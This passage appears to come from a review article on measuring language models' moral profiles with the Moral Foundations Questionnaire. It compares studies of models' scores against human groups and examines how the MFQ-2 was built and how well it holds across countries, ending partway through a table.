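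Low loyalty ratings can have causes other than politics. In one of the loyalty scenes, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. Kirgis points out that scenes like this often set loyalty against honesty, which developers train their models to value. A model that excuses the employee may be favoring honesty rather than expressing a liberal view.

Kirgis also tested whether the foundations correlate across models as the theory predicts, with care and fairness in one group and loyalty, authority and purity in the other. He ranked the models by their average score on each foundation and calculated how closely the rankings agreed. The strongest correlations were among loyalty, authority and purity, which supports grouping them. Care was not strongly correlated with fairness, but it rose and fell with authority and purity. Kirgis attributes this to companies'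 efforts to prevent toxic output, which might make a model stricter about insults, disrespect and disgusting behavior alike.

He then used principal component analysis, which summarizes many scores with a few new ones, to find how the models differed most. They differed most in loyalty. The next largest difference was a trade-off between purity on one side and fairness and liberty on the other. Models from the same company tended to cluster.

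That clustering weakens the case for a human-like structure, and Kirgis is right to call his results preliminary. Twenty-one models from six companies provide less independent evidence about how foundations go together than 21 unrelated people would, because models such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 probably share much of their training. If one company's models are lenient about everything in the binding group, that company alone can produce a good part of the correlation.

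The Norwegian study by Andersen and Dichas uses the MFQ-1. Only Gemma 4, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B passed its attention checks on the normal scale. Each foundation score is a sum from 6 to 36, and the 1,282 Norwegian respondents averaged 26.7 for care, 27.0 for fairness, 21.6 for loyalty, 22.0 for authority and 20.0 for purity.

Averaged over the normal and reversed scales, Gemma 4 scored 33.0 on care and 33.3 on fairness, more than six points above the Norwegians, and scored close to them on the binding foundations. Qwen3-14B was above the Norwegians by a smaller margin on care and fairness, but its purity score of 26.7 was 1.3 standard deviations above their average. Qwen3-8B had a similar purity score on the normal scale and was the only one of the three models to score below the Norwegians on care.

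The three binding foundations therefore don't group together in either Qwen model. Both models score as high on purity as on care or fairness, while Norwegians score well below both individualizing foundations on all three binding ones. Andersen and Dichas interpret this as a coherent profile that differs from the human one. Even Gemma 4's binding scores are less settled than they appear from the average, since its purity score on the normal scale alone was 24.7, nearly five points above the Norwegian average.

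### Why the binding scores conflict

| Study | Instrument | Source of the scores | Human comparison | Binding foundations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdulhai and colleagues | MFQ-1 | 50 runs per item | American and Korean political groups | Profile nearest to conservatives or moderates |
| Pellert and colleagues | MFQ-1 | Probabilities of the options | Moderate Americans | Above on all three |
| Smith-Vaniz and colleagues | Moral statements from 2009 | Written ratings at one or two temperatures | American liberals and conservatives | Above both groups on all three |
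| Kirgis | Vignettes | Ten runs, or token probabilities | Representative American adults | Below on all three |
| Andersen and Dichas | Norwegian MFQ-1 | Token probabilities | Norwegian adults | Purity above in Qwen3, Gemma 4 near the average |

The age of the models is the most obvious possible explanation for the conflicting results. GPT-3, PaLM and the BERT relatives all predate 2023 and looked conservative, while Kirgis mostly tested models from 2024 and 2025. He also found that more capable models were further from the human averages. But Smith-Vaniz and colleagues published at about the same time as Kirgis, and their results point in the opposite direction even though three of their four models are close in age to his. Both studies include Claude 3.5 Haiku, but Smith-Vaniz and colleagues do not report its scores separately, so it could be an exception to their average. The Qwen3 models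 are also recent, and their purity scores are high.

These scores are weak evidence about the models people use in October 2026. The GPT-3 engines and PaLM are obsolete, and all six companies in Kirgis's sample have released newer models. The newest model in any of the five studies is a small, 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, and a company's largest model may well have a different profile.

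Chat training may explain part of the conflict. OpenAI is believed to have trained DaVinci3, but not DaVinci2, with human feedback, and Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that this training corrected a conservative bias. They also write that it moved the model away from human populations, but the distances they report are more mixed. DaVinci3 is closer than DaVinci2 to five of the nine human groups, including all three Korean ones, and equally distant from the liberal website volunteers. It is further from the American conservatives and from the conservative and moderate website volunteers. This fits a shift away from American conservatism, but the two models may also differ in other ways.

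The effect on the spread of answers is clearer. For the first ten questions, DaVinci2's answers varied on every item, with standard deviations between 0.45 and 1.17. DaVinci3 gave the same answer every time on five of the ten. Abdulhai and colleagues warn that such confident answers make a model's responses harder to compare with a human distribution. Chat training cannot be the full explanation in any case, because Qwen3-14B has had it too.

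The choice of human comparison group can greatly change how liberal or conservative a model looks. In the table of distances above, DaVinci3 is nearest to conservatives among the website volunteers but nearest to moderates among the American students. The models tested by Smith-Vaniz and colleagues score 1.70 points above liberals on purity and 0.65 above conservatives, so a study with only liberal volunteers would have made their purity scores look extremely high. Kirgis's representative sample presumably includes more older and religious people than a sample of website volunteers, which would raise the human averages on the binding foundations and make any model look more liberal.

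But a score above both liberals and conservatives cannot fall below the average adult just because a different American group is used for comparison. Using Norwegians does not explain the Qwen result either. On the original 0-to-5 scale, the Norwegian averages are within 0.1 of those of politically moderate Americans on four foundations and 0.2 higher on purity, so Qwen3-14B's purity score would look even higher against the Americans.

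The remaining explanation, the instrument itself, is the most convincing. Every scored item on the MFQ-1 counts in the same direction, so a model that agrees with everything gets a 5 on all five foundations. Such a model exceeds people most on the binding foundations, where people score lowest. Of the two attention checks, only the item about being good at math can detect this habit, because an attentive respondent should give it a low rating. Qwen3-14B passed that check, so its purity score probably reflects more than a tendency to agree. The statements in the 2009 study pose a similar risk, which Smith-Vaniz and colleagues acknowledge.

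The vignettes differ from the questionnaire in subject as well as format. A model can rate chastity as an important virtue and also be lenient about a man who has sex with a frozen chicken before cooking it, one of the purity scenes Kirgis used, without either answer being a mistake. The questionnaire covers what matters in general, while the scene concerns one strange act that harms nobody. Kirgis cites earlier researchers who gave models both instruments and found substantial inconsistencies between the answers. To test the remaining explanations cleanly, researchers would need to give the same current models both instruments and compare them with people who had also taken both.

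### Political labels and invented people

Besides measuring default profiles, researchers tell a model to answer as a liberal or a conservative and check whether its scores move toward those of real liberals and conservatives. This test has an advantage over the default comparison because the researcher knows which profile the model is supposed to produce.

When Abdulhai and colleagues put "You are politically liberal" at the start of the prompt for DaVinci2, the distance between its scores and those of American liberal students fell from 4.83 to 2.60. It also moved closer to the other two liberal groups. The conservative prompt, however, increased the model's distance from conservative website volunteers from 1.23 to 2.44, and also moved it away from American and Korean conservatives. This was mainly because the model gave fairness less weight than real conservatives do. Abdulhai and colleagues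 suspect that it learned a caricature of conservatism from its training text.

Smith-Vaniz and colleagues repeated the test with newer models, then added 28 personas, half liberal and half conservative, based on survey data about which Americans hold which views. One conservative is a 61-year-old Protestant who owns a hardware store in small-town Iowa and worries about competition from big chains. One liberal is a 27-year-old who runs a technology company in Singapore, an odd choice for a comparison with American liberals.

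The next table gives the models' scores minus those of the matching human group. The signs are reconstructed because the published table puts a minus sign on every gap for a political label and on none for a persona. For example, the default loyalty score was 0.95 above the liberals' score, and the liberal label changed it by 0.76. The published gap of 0.20 fits only if the label lowered the model's score to slightly above the liberals' score.

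| Foundation | Liberal label | Liberal personas | Conservative label | Conservative personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | +0.22 | +0.29 | +0.80 | +0.56 |
| Fairness | +0.09 | −0.07 | +0.63 | +0.29 |
| Loyalty | +0.20 | −0.16 | +0.80 | +1.13 |
| Authority | −0.29 | −0.54 | +0.44 | +1.38 |
| Purity | +0.03 | −0.15 | +0.49 | +1.38 |

The liberal label worked fairly well, lowering authority by 1.59 points and purity by 1.67 and bringing every foundation to within 0.3 points of human liberals' scores. The conservative label changed no score by more than 0.34, so the models still scored higher than human conservatives on every foundation. DaVinci2 had failed differently, by scoring fairness too low.

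The personas made the conservative answers much less realistic. On authority, the gap was 1.38 points (2.64 standard deviations), the largest difference between any two sets of answers in the study. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues see this as stereotyping. The models' versions of Iowa hardware store owners seem to agree with nearly every statement in favor of obedience or chastity, although real ones disagree with one another about both. This result is a concern for anyone who uses a model to simulate survey respondents, because adding realistic detail made the simulation worse.

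Andersen and Dichas had more success with a persona that has no party label. It describes an adult on a Norwegian survey panel who grew up in a Nordic welfare society. The persona reduced the squared distance from the average Norwegian, described in the previous section, from 3.65 to 2.05 for Gemma 4 and from 6.26 to 2.37 for Qwen3-14B. They stress that the persona contains no information about the Norwegians' scores, but it does say that the person has a moderate moral outlook typical of Norwegians. The word "moderate" might pull answers toward the middle of the scale for any country. Ruling that out would require testing a similar persona for a population with more extreme averages.

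They also wrote one persona who cares about vulnerable individuals and another who values loyalty, institutions and tradition. To measure the effect, they added the rise in individualizing scores under the first persona to the rise in binding scores under the second. Out of a possible 60 points, the total was 32.6 for Gemma 4 and about 20 for each of the Qwen3 models. Two of the models that failed the attention checks moved by less than 2 points, which is further evidence that they were not responding to the content of the items.

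Changing one foundation's score on its own proved much harder. Andersen and Dichas tried activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations instead of its prompt. They ran one sentence about loyalty and one about betrayal through the model, subtracted the resulting activations, and added five times the difference to the same layer while the model answered the questionnaire. Gemma 4's loyalty score rose by 5.7 points, but authority rose by 8.4 and purity by 5.9. Steering toward betrayal raised loyalty by 1.0 instead of lowering it. In the Qwen3 models, the five scores became almost identical.

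That experiment also shows that a small distance from a human average can mean little. When Andersen and Dichas pushed Gemma 4 toward betrayal, its squared distance from the Norwegian average, the usual measure of similarity, fell from 5.42 to 1.87. It fell because the push flattened the profile, lowering care and fairness from nearly 35 to just under 30, and not because Gemma 4 had come to think any more like Norwegians. They used only one pair of sentences and one layer, so better methods may still separate the foundations.

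### Raising one foundation and asking for a donation

Abdulhai and colleagues also searched for prompts that would make DaVinci2 score higher on one foundation than on the others, then tested whether these prompts changed its behavior on another task. In a simulated conversation, a charity employee asked the model to donate to Save the Children. If the model was willing, it could choose $10, $20, $50, $100 or $250. They ran the conversation 20 times for each prompt.

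| Foundation the prompt raised | Prompt | Average donation |
|---|---|---|
| Care | "You do not like to cause harm." | $88 |
| Fairness | "You believe the rich and poor should be treated with equity." | $108 |
| Loyalty | "You would sacrifice yourself for your country." | $145 |
| Authority | "You believe in traditional roles." | $98 |
| Purity | "You believe that some people are more important than others." | $112 |
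| None | No prompt | $93 |

The prompt that raised the purity score most doesn't mention anything pure or sacred, and sounds more like a statement about rank. Abdulhai and colleagues also tried "You believe in purity" and "You are religious", which raised the score less. They found no prompt that raised fairness without also raising care.

The donations are also odd. The care prompt, which should make a model more generous to children in need, led to a slightly smaller average donation than no prompt. The model gave the most with the loyalty prompt. When the prompt called it politically conservative, it gave only $24 on average and usually refused to donate. Yet conservatives in the United States give somewhat more to charity than liberals, according to research that Abdulhai and colleagues cite.

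They take the differences as evidence that questionnaire scores correspond to behavior elsewhere. The experiment supports only the weaker claim that one sentence in a prompt can change both the scores and the behavior. A model playing someone who would die for their country might give generously because the sentence describes a self-sacrificing person, regardless of how it affects the loyalty score. To show that the moral profile matters, a researcher would need to write several differently worded prompts that raise the loyalty score by the same amount and check whether donations rise with all of them.

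### What a liberal or conservative profile means

Researchers interpret a person's profile politically because Graham and colleagues found that foundation scores correlate with political views among Americans. A model doesn't vote or belong to a party, so researchers who call its profile liberal are applying a correlation from a population that doesn't include it.

The borrowed political label is also specific to one country. The average Norwegian scores much like a politically moderate American, but the two may not agree on taxes or public health care. A model that matched both would be "moderate" in each country, but the word would refer to different policies. Country also matters for an actual model, DaVinci3, which is almost equally distant from Korean liberals (1.83) and Korean moderates (1.82) but much further from American liberals (3.87) than from American moderates (2.62).

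Even within the United States, calling a profile "liberal" can mean that it is closest to the average liberal's, that care and fairness are far above the other foundations, or that the binding scores are lower than most people's. A profile can fit one of these meanings without fitting the others. Gemma 4 looks very liberal in the second sense, because the gap between its individualizing and binding scores is about 11 points, twice that of the Norwegians. This gap comes from unusually high care and fairness, while its binding scores are about average. American liberals typically have a wide gap because their binding scores are low.

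The fairness score is also a poor guide to a model's politics, because it mixes support for equal shares with support for rewarding effort. Claude Sonnet 4.5's default score of 3.00 is below the 3.4 of moderate Americans, but few readers would conclude that the model is right of the American center.

Researchers can ask models about politics directly. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) reports that earlier studies mapping commercial models' political positions often found left-libertarian leanings. This agrees with Kirgis's vignette results but conflicts with the conservative-looking profiles from the questionnaires. The same paper notes a lack of systematic research on whether particular moral priorities cause a model's political leanings. Until there is some, "Qwen3-14B scores 1.3 standard deviations above Norwegian adults on the purity items" is a much safer claim than "Qwen3-14B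 is conservative," because it specifies the comparison group and the test, and it would still be true if the model favored left-wing policies.

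## How the 2023 revision was built and how well it holds across countries

On the MFQ-1, the average Norwegian and the average politically moderate American get almost the same scores. Those scores can show that the two have almost the same moral concerns only if the questionnaire has scalar invariance, meaning that people with the same concerns get the same scores on average in any country. Psychologists repeatedly failed to find scalar invariance in the MFQ-1. The MFQ-2 was designed to produce comparable answers across countries and to correct what the theory had assumed about fairness.

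### The dispute over the MFQ-1

In the hardest test, a research team gave a 20-item short form to university students in 27 countries. The team planned to check configural, metric and scalar invariance in turn, but the five-factor model failed before the first step. In each of the first nine countries, it produced at least one estimated correlation between two foundations above 1, which is impossible and usually means that a model has more factors than the answers can support. When the researchers let the items regroup, only 10 of the 20 were most closely tied to the foundation they were written for.

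The conditions were not ideal, since the short form has only four items per foundation and everyone answered them in the same order. But a questionnaire about general beliefs, which psychologists from several countries developed together, performed much better in the same survey, so the students and the survey method were probably not the main problem.

Mohammad Atari, who later led the revision, had similar difficulties when he and two colleagues compared Iran with the United States. Atari and colleagues recount that the items did not form the same five factors in both countries, and that the loadings and intercepts differed. Some items were also hard to translate, including the one about certain acts being wrong because they are unnatural.

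Comparisons within one country can fail too. The lecture slides *Operationalising Moral Foundations Theory* list a 2016 study that found equal loadings but unequal intercepts for Black and white Americans, and a 2023 study that found a lack of invariance between social classes in Sweden. According to the slides, the theory's main proponents have mostly ignored these problems in their reviews.

Dogruyol, Alper and Yilmaz reached a more favorable conclusion in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* (2019). They used the short form in 30 societies and found that five factors fit the answers from both WEIRD and non-WEIRD ones. But the loadings differed between the two groups, so neither metric nor scalar invariance held. Atari and colleagues also object to splitting societies into two groups, because societies differ from the United States by degrees. Pooling many countries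 can hide differences that a country-by-country test would reveal. The two sides disagree about whether the five factors exist everywhere, but neither side's results justify comparing national averages.

Some of the poor fit comes from the questionnaire's two formats. People who give high relevance ratings in general will do so for cruelty and chastity alike, which makes those items correlate for reasons unrelated to the foundations. Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Morality*, analyzed data from 464,229 people and got a much better fit with a model that separates the two influences:

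answer = foundation + format (relevance or judgment) + everything else.

This helps researchers who fit such models, but nearly every study of language models adds up six answers instead, and that sum still contains the effect of the format.

### Two principles inside fairness

The revision also responded to critics who complained that moral foundations theory had no place for people's objections to inequality. Suppose two gardeners together earn $900 for a job on which one worked 20 hours and the other 10. One person might think it fair to give them $450 each, while another might think it fair to give $600 to the first and $300 to the second.

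Atari and colleagues took the distinction from earlier work. Rai and Fiske (2011) had described equality as a concern for even balance, which includes equal treatment, an equal say, equal opportunity and identical shares. Proportionality, in their account, requires rewards and punishments to match what each person has contributed or done wrong. Meindl and colleagues (2019) then analyzed people's motives for justice and their preferences about redistributing resources, and found that beliefs about equality and proportionality were separable. (Many psychologists call proportionality "equity", but Atari and colleagues avoid that word because people now also use it for equal outcomes between groups.)

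Support for the two principles can vary independently. A person can want hard workers to earn more and also want much less inequality than there is now, as some economically conservative but socially liberal Americans do. Someone else may care about neither.

Graham and colleagues set out five criteria in 2013 that a concern should meet to count as a foundation. It should come up when people judge others' behavior, provoke quick feelings, appear in many cultures, show signs of being innate, and have a plausible evolutionary explanation. Atari and colleagues argue that equality and proportionality each meet all five, citing research on children, other primates and the evolution of cooperation. Their own surveys mainly test whether the concerns appear in many cultures, so the claim that both are innate foundations depends on that older research. The surveys can support the more modest claim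 that people's answers about equal shares and about merit vary separately.

### From 116 items to 36

Atari and colleagues wrote entirely new items and narrowed them down in four rounds. Each round included participants from at least two countries, so that no single population would decide which items stayed.

| Study and date | Respondents | Countries | Items tested | Items kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
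| 1a, August 2020 | 840 | India, United States | 116 | 90 |
| 1b, September 2020 | 971 | India, Iran, United States | 90 | 71 |
| 1c, January 2021 | 1,549 | China, Ecuador, United States | 71 | 49, plus one new |
| 2, May 2021 | 3,902 | 19 others | 50 | 36 |
| 3, September 2021 | 1,410 | Canada, India, United States | 36 | 36 |

In the first round, they dropped items that nearly everyone rated very high or very low, and items only weakly related to the rest of their foundation. Later they removed items that repeated others or were tied to several foundations. They chose Iran for the second round because the MFQ-1 had worked so badly there. They stopped at 100 Iranians instead of the planned 200 because economic sanctions prevented them from paying anyone. For the third round, they wanted countries as culturally distant from one another as feasible.

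The new questionnaire has no relevance section. All 36 items are statements, six for each foundation, and respondents rate how well each describes them or their opinions, from 1 (does not describe me at all) to 5 (describes me extremely well). Because the theory treats moral judgments as quick intuitions, Atari and colleagues wrote many items about feelings. One of the care items is "It pains me when I see someone ignoring the needs of another human being." Such items bring the questionnaire closer to the theory when people answer it, but a language model's ratings of them may depend on whether its developers trained it to deny having feelings.

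The original item list, which Atari and colleagues published in a supplement, included several items for which agreement lowers the score, such as "It is not my problem that someone else has suffered in their life." People who disagree with that should score high on care, and in the United States the item's correlation with the MFQ-1 care score was −.35. In India it was only −.05, and Atari and colleagues dropped the item in the first round. None of the final 36 items is scored this way, so a person or model that agrees strongly with everything gets a 5 on all six foundations. The MFQ-1 has the same weakness.

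The list also included statements about giving people resources according to their needs, which Atari and colleagues had classified under proportionality. They kept none of these statements, so no score reflects the view that the sickest patients should get the most care.

The number of foundations was also partly a choice. A standard method for estimating the number of factors in the second-round answers suggested between five and seven, depending on the settings. The team chose six, as their theory required. That is a reasonable use of theory, but the data were only compatible with six foundations and did not establish that number.

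Psychologists often describe the MFQ-2 as based on 25 populations, counting five countries from the first three rounds, 19 added in the fourth and Canada, added in the last. The tests of invariance used only the 19 from Study 2: Argentina, Belgium, Chile, Colombia, Egypt, France, Ireland, Japan, Kenya, Mexico, Morocco, New Zealand, Nigeria, Peru, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates. They did not include the United States, China or India, so comparing a country's MFQ-2 averages with American ones goes beyond what the tests covered.

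### Fit and reliability

Atari and colleagues used two models to assess how well six factors fit the answers. The first, an exploratory structural equation model, allows every item to be related to all six factors. The second, an ordinary confirmatory model, ties each item only to its own factor and has to fit in all 19 countries.

The comparative fit index, or CFI, measures how far a model improves on one in which no items are related. It has a maximum of 1, and researchers usually want at least .95, although many accept .90. The root-mean-square error of approximation, or RMSEA, measures the remaining misfit relative to the model's complexity, and should be below about .06. The flexible model had a CFI of .979 and an RMSEA of .024, both excellent. The strict model, which researchers implicitly use when they average six items into a loyalty score, had a CFI of .896 and an RMSEA of .052.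 Atari and colleagues say the strict model fits well, and the RMSEA supports this, but the CFI is below even the more lenient standard of .90.

In the flexible model, all the care items load at least .64 on care, but seven of the 36 items load below .30 on their own factor (three for purity, two for loyalty and two for proportionality). Four of these seven load more strongly on authority than on the foundation they are supposed to measure. For instance, the item about being happy when people are recognized on their merits loads .27 on proportionality and .40 on authority.

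The scales nevertheless have high internal consistency. Atari and colleagues report omega, which is similar to Cronbach's alpha but does not assume that every item is equally related to the trait. For a scale with one factor and standardized items,

ω = (sum of loadings)² / [(sum of loadings)² + sum of leftover variances].

If six items all have loadings of .7, each has a leftover variance of 1 − .7² = .51. The loadings sum to 4.2, so omega (ω) is 4.2² / (4.2² + 6 × .51) = .85. Across the 19 countries and six foundations, omega ranged from .73 for purity in Japan to .95 for equality in Switzerland, all above the conventional minimum of .70.

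A scale can have high consistency even when some of its items load on other foundations, because omega measures only how closely the answers go together. The answers to the loyalty items could go together because of loyalty, or because people who respect authority also agree with statements about teams and communities.

Study 3 gives the fairest comparison with the old questionnaire because the same people answered both. Alpha for care rose from .70 to .89. Alpha for fairness was .67, while the two foundations that replaced it, equality and proportionality, scored .87 and .78. Alpha for loyalty, authority and purity was already above .80 and hardly changed. The MFQ-2 is therefore a clear improvement for the individualizing foundations, which had been the least reliable.

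### Which averages can be compared

Exact scalar invariance is nearly impossible across 19 countries, because one odd translation in one country is enough to break it. Atari and colleagues used a less strict technique called alignment. It fits the six-factor model separately in each country, then estimates the country averages so that most items function similarly across countries and the remaining differences are confined to as few items as possible.

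In a simplified example, people in two countries give the same average answers to five loyalty items, but people in the second country score 0.9 lower on the sixth. A plain six-item average would put the second country 0.15 lower on loyalty. Alignment penalizes each item's discrepancy by roughly its square root, so one large discrepancy adds less to the total penalty than several small ones. If the countries are equally loyal and only the sixth item differs, the penalty is √0.9 ≈ 0.95. If the second country is 0.15 less loyal, five items are off by 0.15 and the sixth by 0.75, and the penalty is 5 × √0.15 + √0.75 ≈ 2.80. The first penalty is smaller, so alignment estimates that the countries are equally loyal and flags the sixth item.

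Researchers then count the flagged parameters. The method's developers suggest trusting the comparison if no more than 25% of the parameters differ between countries. Each foundation has 114 intercepts (6 items in each of 19 countries). The published percentages correspond to the counts in this table.

| Foundation | Average omega | Items with loadings below .30 | Intercepts that differ, of 114 |
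|---|---|---|---|
| Care | .90 | 0 | 6 (5.3%) |
| Equality | .89 | 0 | 25 (21.9%) |
| Proportionality | .83 | 2 | 13 (11.4%) |
| Loyalty | .89 | 2 | 28 (24.6%) |
| Authority | .86 | 0 | 19 (16.7%) |
| Purity | .82 | 3 | 45 (39.5%) |

Loyalty passes narrowly, since one more differing intercept would have brought it to 29, or 25.4%, which is over the limit. Purity fails clearly, and Atari and colleagues advise caution about comparing countries on it. They trace the failure mostly to Argentina and Chile, but those countries account for only 10 of the 45 purity intercepts that differ. Without those two countries, about a third of purity's intercepts would still differ. The item about treating the human body "like a temple" was the least stable across countries.

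The loadings varied much less across countries. None differed for the first five foundations, and only 2.6% did for purity, so it is fairly safe to compare how a foundation, even purity, relates to religion or age in different countries. A second index, which measures how much of the variation in intercepts reflects real differences in the trait, was at least .989 out of 1 for every foundation. The purity items that differ may therefore not differ by much, but the number of flags doesn't show how far they would move a country's average.

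The published country averages have two complications. The first is that they are plain means of the six items, not the corrected averages that alignment estimates. In the example above, the plain mean would still show the false gap of 0.15. These plain means are also the averages available to researchers who compare a model with a country.

The second is that alignment can only detect items that behave differently from the others. If people in one country tend to choose higher numbers for everything, the intercepts of all six items in a foundation rise together, and the method treats this as stronger moral concern. Reverse-scored items would help reveal this habit, but the MFQ-2 has none. All six foundation scores tend to be higher in countries that are culturally further from the United States, which could mean that people there moralize more or that they use the scale differently.

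### Equality, proportionality and politics

The correlation between people's equality and proportionality scores averaged only .21 across the 19 countries, so one score explains about 4% of the variation in the other. It ranged from −.04 in Belgium, which is indistinguishable from zero, to .47 in the United Arab Emirates. In the mostly American sample of Study 3 it was .02. These figures are the best evidence for splitting fairness into equality and proportionality, because items on a single fairness scale should rise and fall together.

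The high correlation in the Emirates may mean that people there see equality and merit as parts of one idea of justice, or that some respondents rated most items highly. Atari and colleagues favor a cultural explanation and report that the two concerns are more independent in WEIRDer countries (r = .40). But the .40 estimate has a standard error of .32, so the true value could easily be zero.

The two scores relate to political views in opposite directions. Respondents in Study 2 placed themselves on a ten-point left-to-right scale, and Atari and colleagues used all six foundations together to predict those placements.

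| Foundation | Shift to the right per extra point on the foundation |
|---|---|
| Care | −0.25 |
| Equality | −0.57 |
| Proportionality | +0.30 |
| Loyalty | +0.24 |
| Authority | +0.55 |
| Purity | +0.13 |

With the other scores held constant, each extra point on equality moves the model's prediction 0.57 points to the left, and each extra point on proportionality moves it 0.30 points to the right. The old fairness score mixed the two, so some of its relation to politics probably canceled out.

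However, people at both political extremes scored higher on equality than the linear trend predicts, and people near the middle scored higher on proportionality. The table also averages across 19 countries, and "left" and "right" mean different things in, for example, Egypt and New Zealand. An equality score is a better guide to politics than a fairness score, but it is still a poor basis for inferring one respondent's politics.

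### The individualizing and binding groups

Many studies of language models average the foundations into one individualizing and one binding score. Atari and colleagues used a network to test whether people's answers support this grouping. Each foundation is a point, and the line between two points shows how closely their scores are related once the other four are held constant. A program then simulates short random walks along the lines and clusters the points that the walks tend to stay among.

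In the MFQ-1 scores of 262,629 people, collected through a website popular with Americans, care and fairness formed one cluster and the binding foundations (loyalty, authority and purity) formed another, with almost no connection between the two. The MFQ-2 splits fairness into equality and proportionality. In the MFQ-2 scores of 515 Americans, equality clustered with care, but proportionality clustered with the binding foundations. So even in the United States, only the equality half of fairness stays with care on the individualizing side.

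In 16 of the 19 other countries, all six foundations formed a single cluster. The exceptions were Ireland, New Zealand and Peru (the paper mentions four exceptions but names only these three, and 16 plus three makes 19). Ireland and New Zealand had the American pattern. In Peru, equality was grouped with purity, which matches neither of the theory's two groups. Atari and colleagues conclude that the division into two groups is a WEIRD phenomenon, not a universal feature of morality.

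They may be right, but the result has other possible causes. A tendency to give high ratings to everything would raise all the correlations and could merge two clusters into one. The samples were also small, at about 205 people per country, so the networks are less certain than the one drawn from a quarter of a million people. Even so, anyone who averages loyalty, authority and purity into one binding score outside the United States would first need to show that the three go together in the population they are studying.

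The network also shows how central each foundation is, measured by adding up the strengths of its connections. Authority was the most central in 14 countries, loyalty in three (Argentina, Egypt and Saudi Arabia), equality in Belgium and proportionality in Morocco. Four items from other scales are more closely tied to authority than to their own foundation, so authority would look well connected even if respect for authority didn't hold most moral systems together.

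Atari and colleagues also found that care and loyalty were more central in countries culturally more distant from the United States (r = .76 and .62), based on the 14 countries with a measure of that distance. They report that proportionality tended to be more central in less WEIRD countries and equality in more WEIRD ones, but neither result was statistically significant.

### Agreement with other questionnaires

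In Study 3, people completed both versions of the questionnaire along with measures of related traits. Atari and colleagues had registered 18 predictions in advance, and 17 came true. Care correlated with empathic concern at .63, equality with support for redistributing wealth at .56, and proportionality with a preference for rewarding merit at .50. They had also predicted a negative correlation between authority and left-wing authoritarianism, but the two were unrelated. Across 30 measures, the MFQ-2 scores explained 37% of the variation on average, and the MFQ-1 scores 30%. The MFQ-2 scores still explained more when the researchers left out proportionality, so the gain was not just due to the extra scale.

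A score should also be less related to traits that belong to other foundations, but the results here are weaker. The preference for merit correlated .50 with proportionality, but also .50 with loyalty, .47 with purity and even .42 with equality. Right-wing authoritarianism correlated slightly more with purity (.73) than with authority (.69).

Even more strangely, people with more psychopathic traits scored higher on equality (.32) and purity (.43). Moral foundations theory offers no obvious reason why people who enjoy manipulating others would also value purity. If some respondents gave high ratings to nearly every statement, including those about manipulation, they would produce this pattern. The participants had passed three attention checks, but people can pay attention and still give high ratings to most statements.

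Purity also remains strongly related to religion. The MFQ-1 had an item about whether God would approve of an action, so its purity score partly measured religious belief. The MFQ-2 does not mention God, but its purity score still correlated at .72 with religiosity. The three strongest purity items concern chastity, virginity before marriage and unusual sexual fetishes, while the other three concern the sacredness of the human body, natural medicines and foul language. A high purity score therefore reflects conservative views about sex more than views on the other three topics.

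### Independent tests and likely replies

Other researchers have begun testing the MFQ-2. Dogruyol, Velioglu and colleagues (2024) report validating its six-factor structure. They also compared moral foundations theory with a rival, Morality as Cooperation, which derives morality from the problems of cooperating. *Operationalising Moral Foundations Theory* describes their study as a partial replication. In Italy, the answers of 947 adults supported six factors with acceptable reliability. In *The Spanish moral foundations questionnaire-2*, Magallares, Frisari and Catena-Fernández (2026) found adequate reliability in four studies, two of which related the scores to prejudice against migrants and people with obesity.

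These results are encouraging, particularly because most came from people who did not design the questionnaire. But a validation within one country can only show that the six scales work there. Testing whether a loyalty score of 3.5 means the same in Italy and Spain requires a joint analysis of both countries' intercepts.

The loyalty scale needs more work. Zakharin and Bates found that loyalty in the MFQ-1 was really two factors, one for the clan and one for the country. They did not test the MFQ-2, but its loadings seem to split in a very similar way. The three items about one's country load between .70 and .83, while the other three, about a sports team and one's community, load at .10, .27 and .37.

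The history of two of those items suggests the same thing. In the original list, they were about loving one's country and being proud when a compatriot wins an international competition, and Atari and colleagues found loadings of .73 and .55 for them in the second round. In the final version, "community" replaces "country", and the loadings are about half as large. The two analyses used different countries and sets of items, so the change of wording may not explain the whole drop. But someone devoted to their neighborhood and indifferent to their country would get a middling loyalty score, as would someone with the opposite priorities.

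Atari and colleagues would probably reply that they wanted breadth. They say each foundation covers a wide range of concerns, and that they avoided narrowing the scales just to make the items more alike. Six nearly identical questions about patriotism would have had better loadings but measured loyalty less well. This is a good argument for keeping the community items, but it also means a single loyalty score hides a difference between the country and community items that researchers may care about. Researchers could easily report the three country items separately.

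"Morality Beyond the WEIRD" presents six foundations as the most economical description for now and says that others will probably be added, with liberty, honor and ownership among the candidates. It criticizes Morality as Cooperation because that theory's list of seven leaves out purity, which matters most in the less WEIRD countries. This objection is weaker because purity is also the foundation on which the MFQ-2 compares countries least well.

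The best defense of the MFQ-2's invariance results is that hardly any questionnaire does better. Sheppard, Bizumic and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, reviewed 233 publications and found no personality instrument with full scalar invariance across cultures. By that standard, approximate invariance on five of six scales is a respectable result. But Sheppard and colleagues treat this finding as a warning against inferring that cultures differ in average personality. The lecture slides mark scalar invariance for the MFQ-2 with a tick, which is too generous for loyalty and wrong for purity.

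The samples also limit what the country comparisons can show. Atari and colleagues matched the people in Study 2 to their countries on age and gender, among other characteristics, but everyone had to be online and educated enough to complete a long survey. None came from small traditional communities that live mainly off the land. The Belgian and Swiss respondents all answered in French, so they can hardly represent Flanders or Zurich. With about 205 people per country and a typical standard deviation of 0.8, chance alone makes a national average uncertain by about 0.11 points either way. That is precise enough to separate Egypt from Japan on loyalty (4.42 and 2.66), but not Belgium from Argentina (3.62 and 3.58).

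## What splitting fairness changes in a model's profile

Many published profiles of language models include a fairness score from the MFQ-1. The MFQ-2 replaces that score with separate scores for equality and proportionality, so anyone comparing an older profile with a newer one has to decide what the old score indicates about each, and in people it indicates very little about either.

### What the old fairness score contained

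In their third study, Atari and colleagues gave both questionnaires to the same 1,410 people, most of them American. The table shows how strongly each MFQ-2 score correlated with old fairness, and which of the five old scores was its closest match. The last column estimates how much of the variation in each new score the five old scores explain together. (The paper does not report this share. To get it, multiply each old score's regression coefficient by its correlation with the new score, then add the five products.)

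| MFQ-2 score | Correlation with old fairness | Closest old score | Variation explained by all five old scores |
|---|---|---|---|
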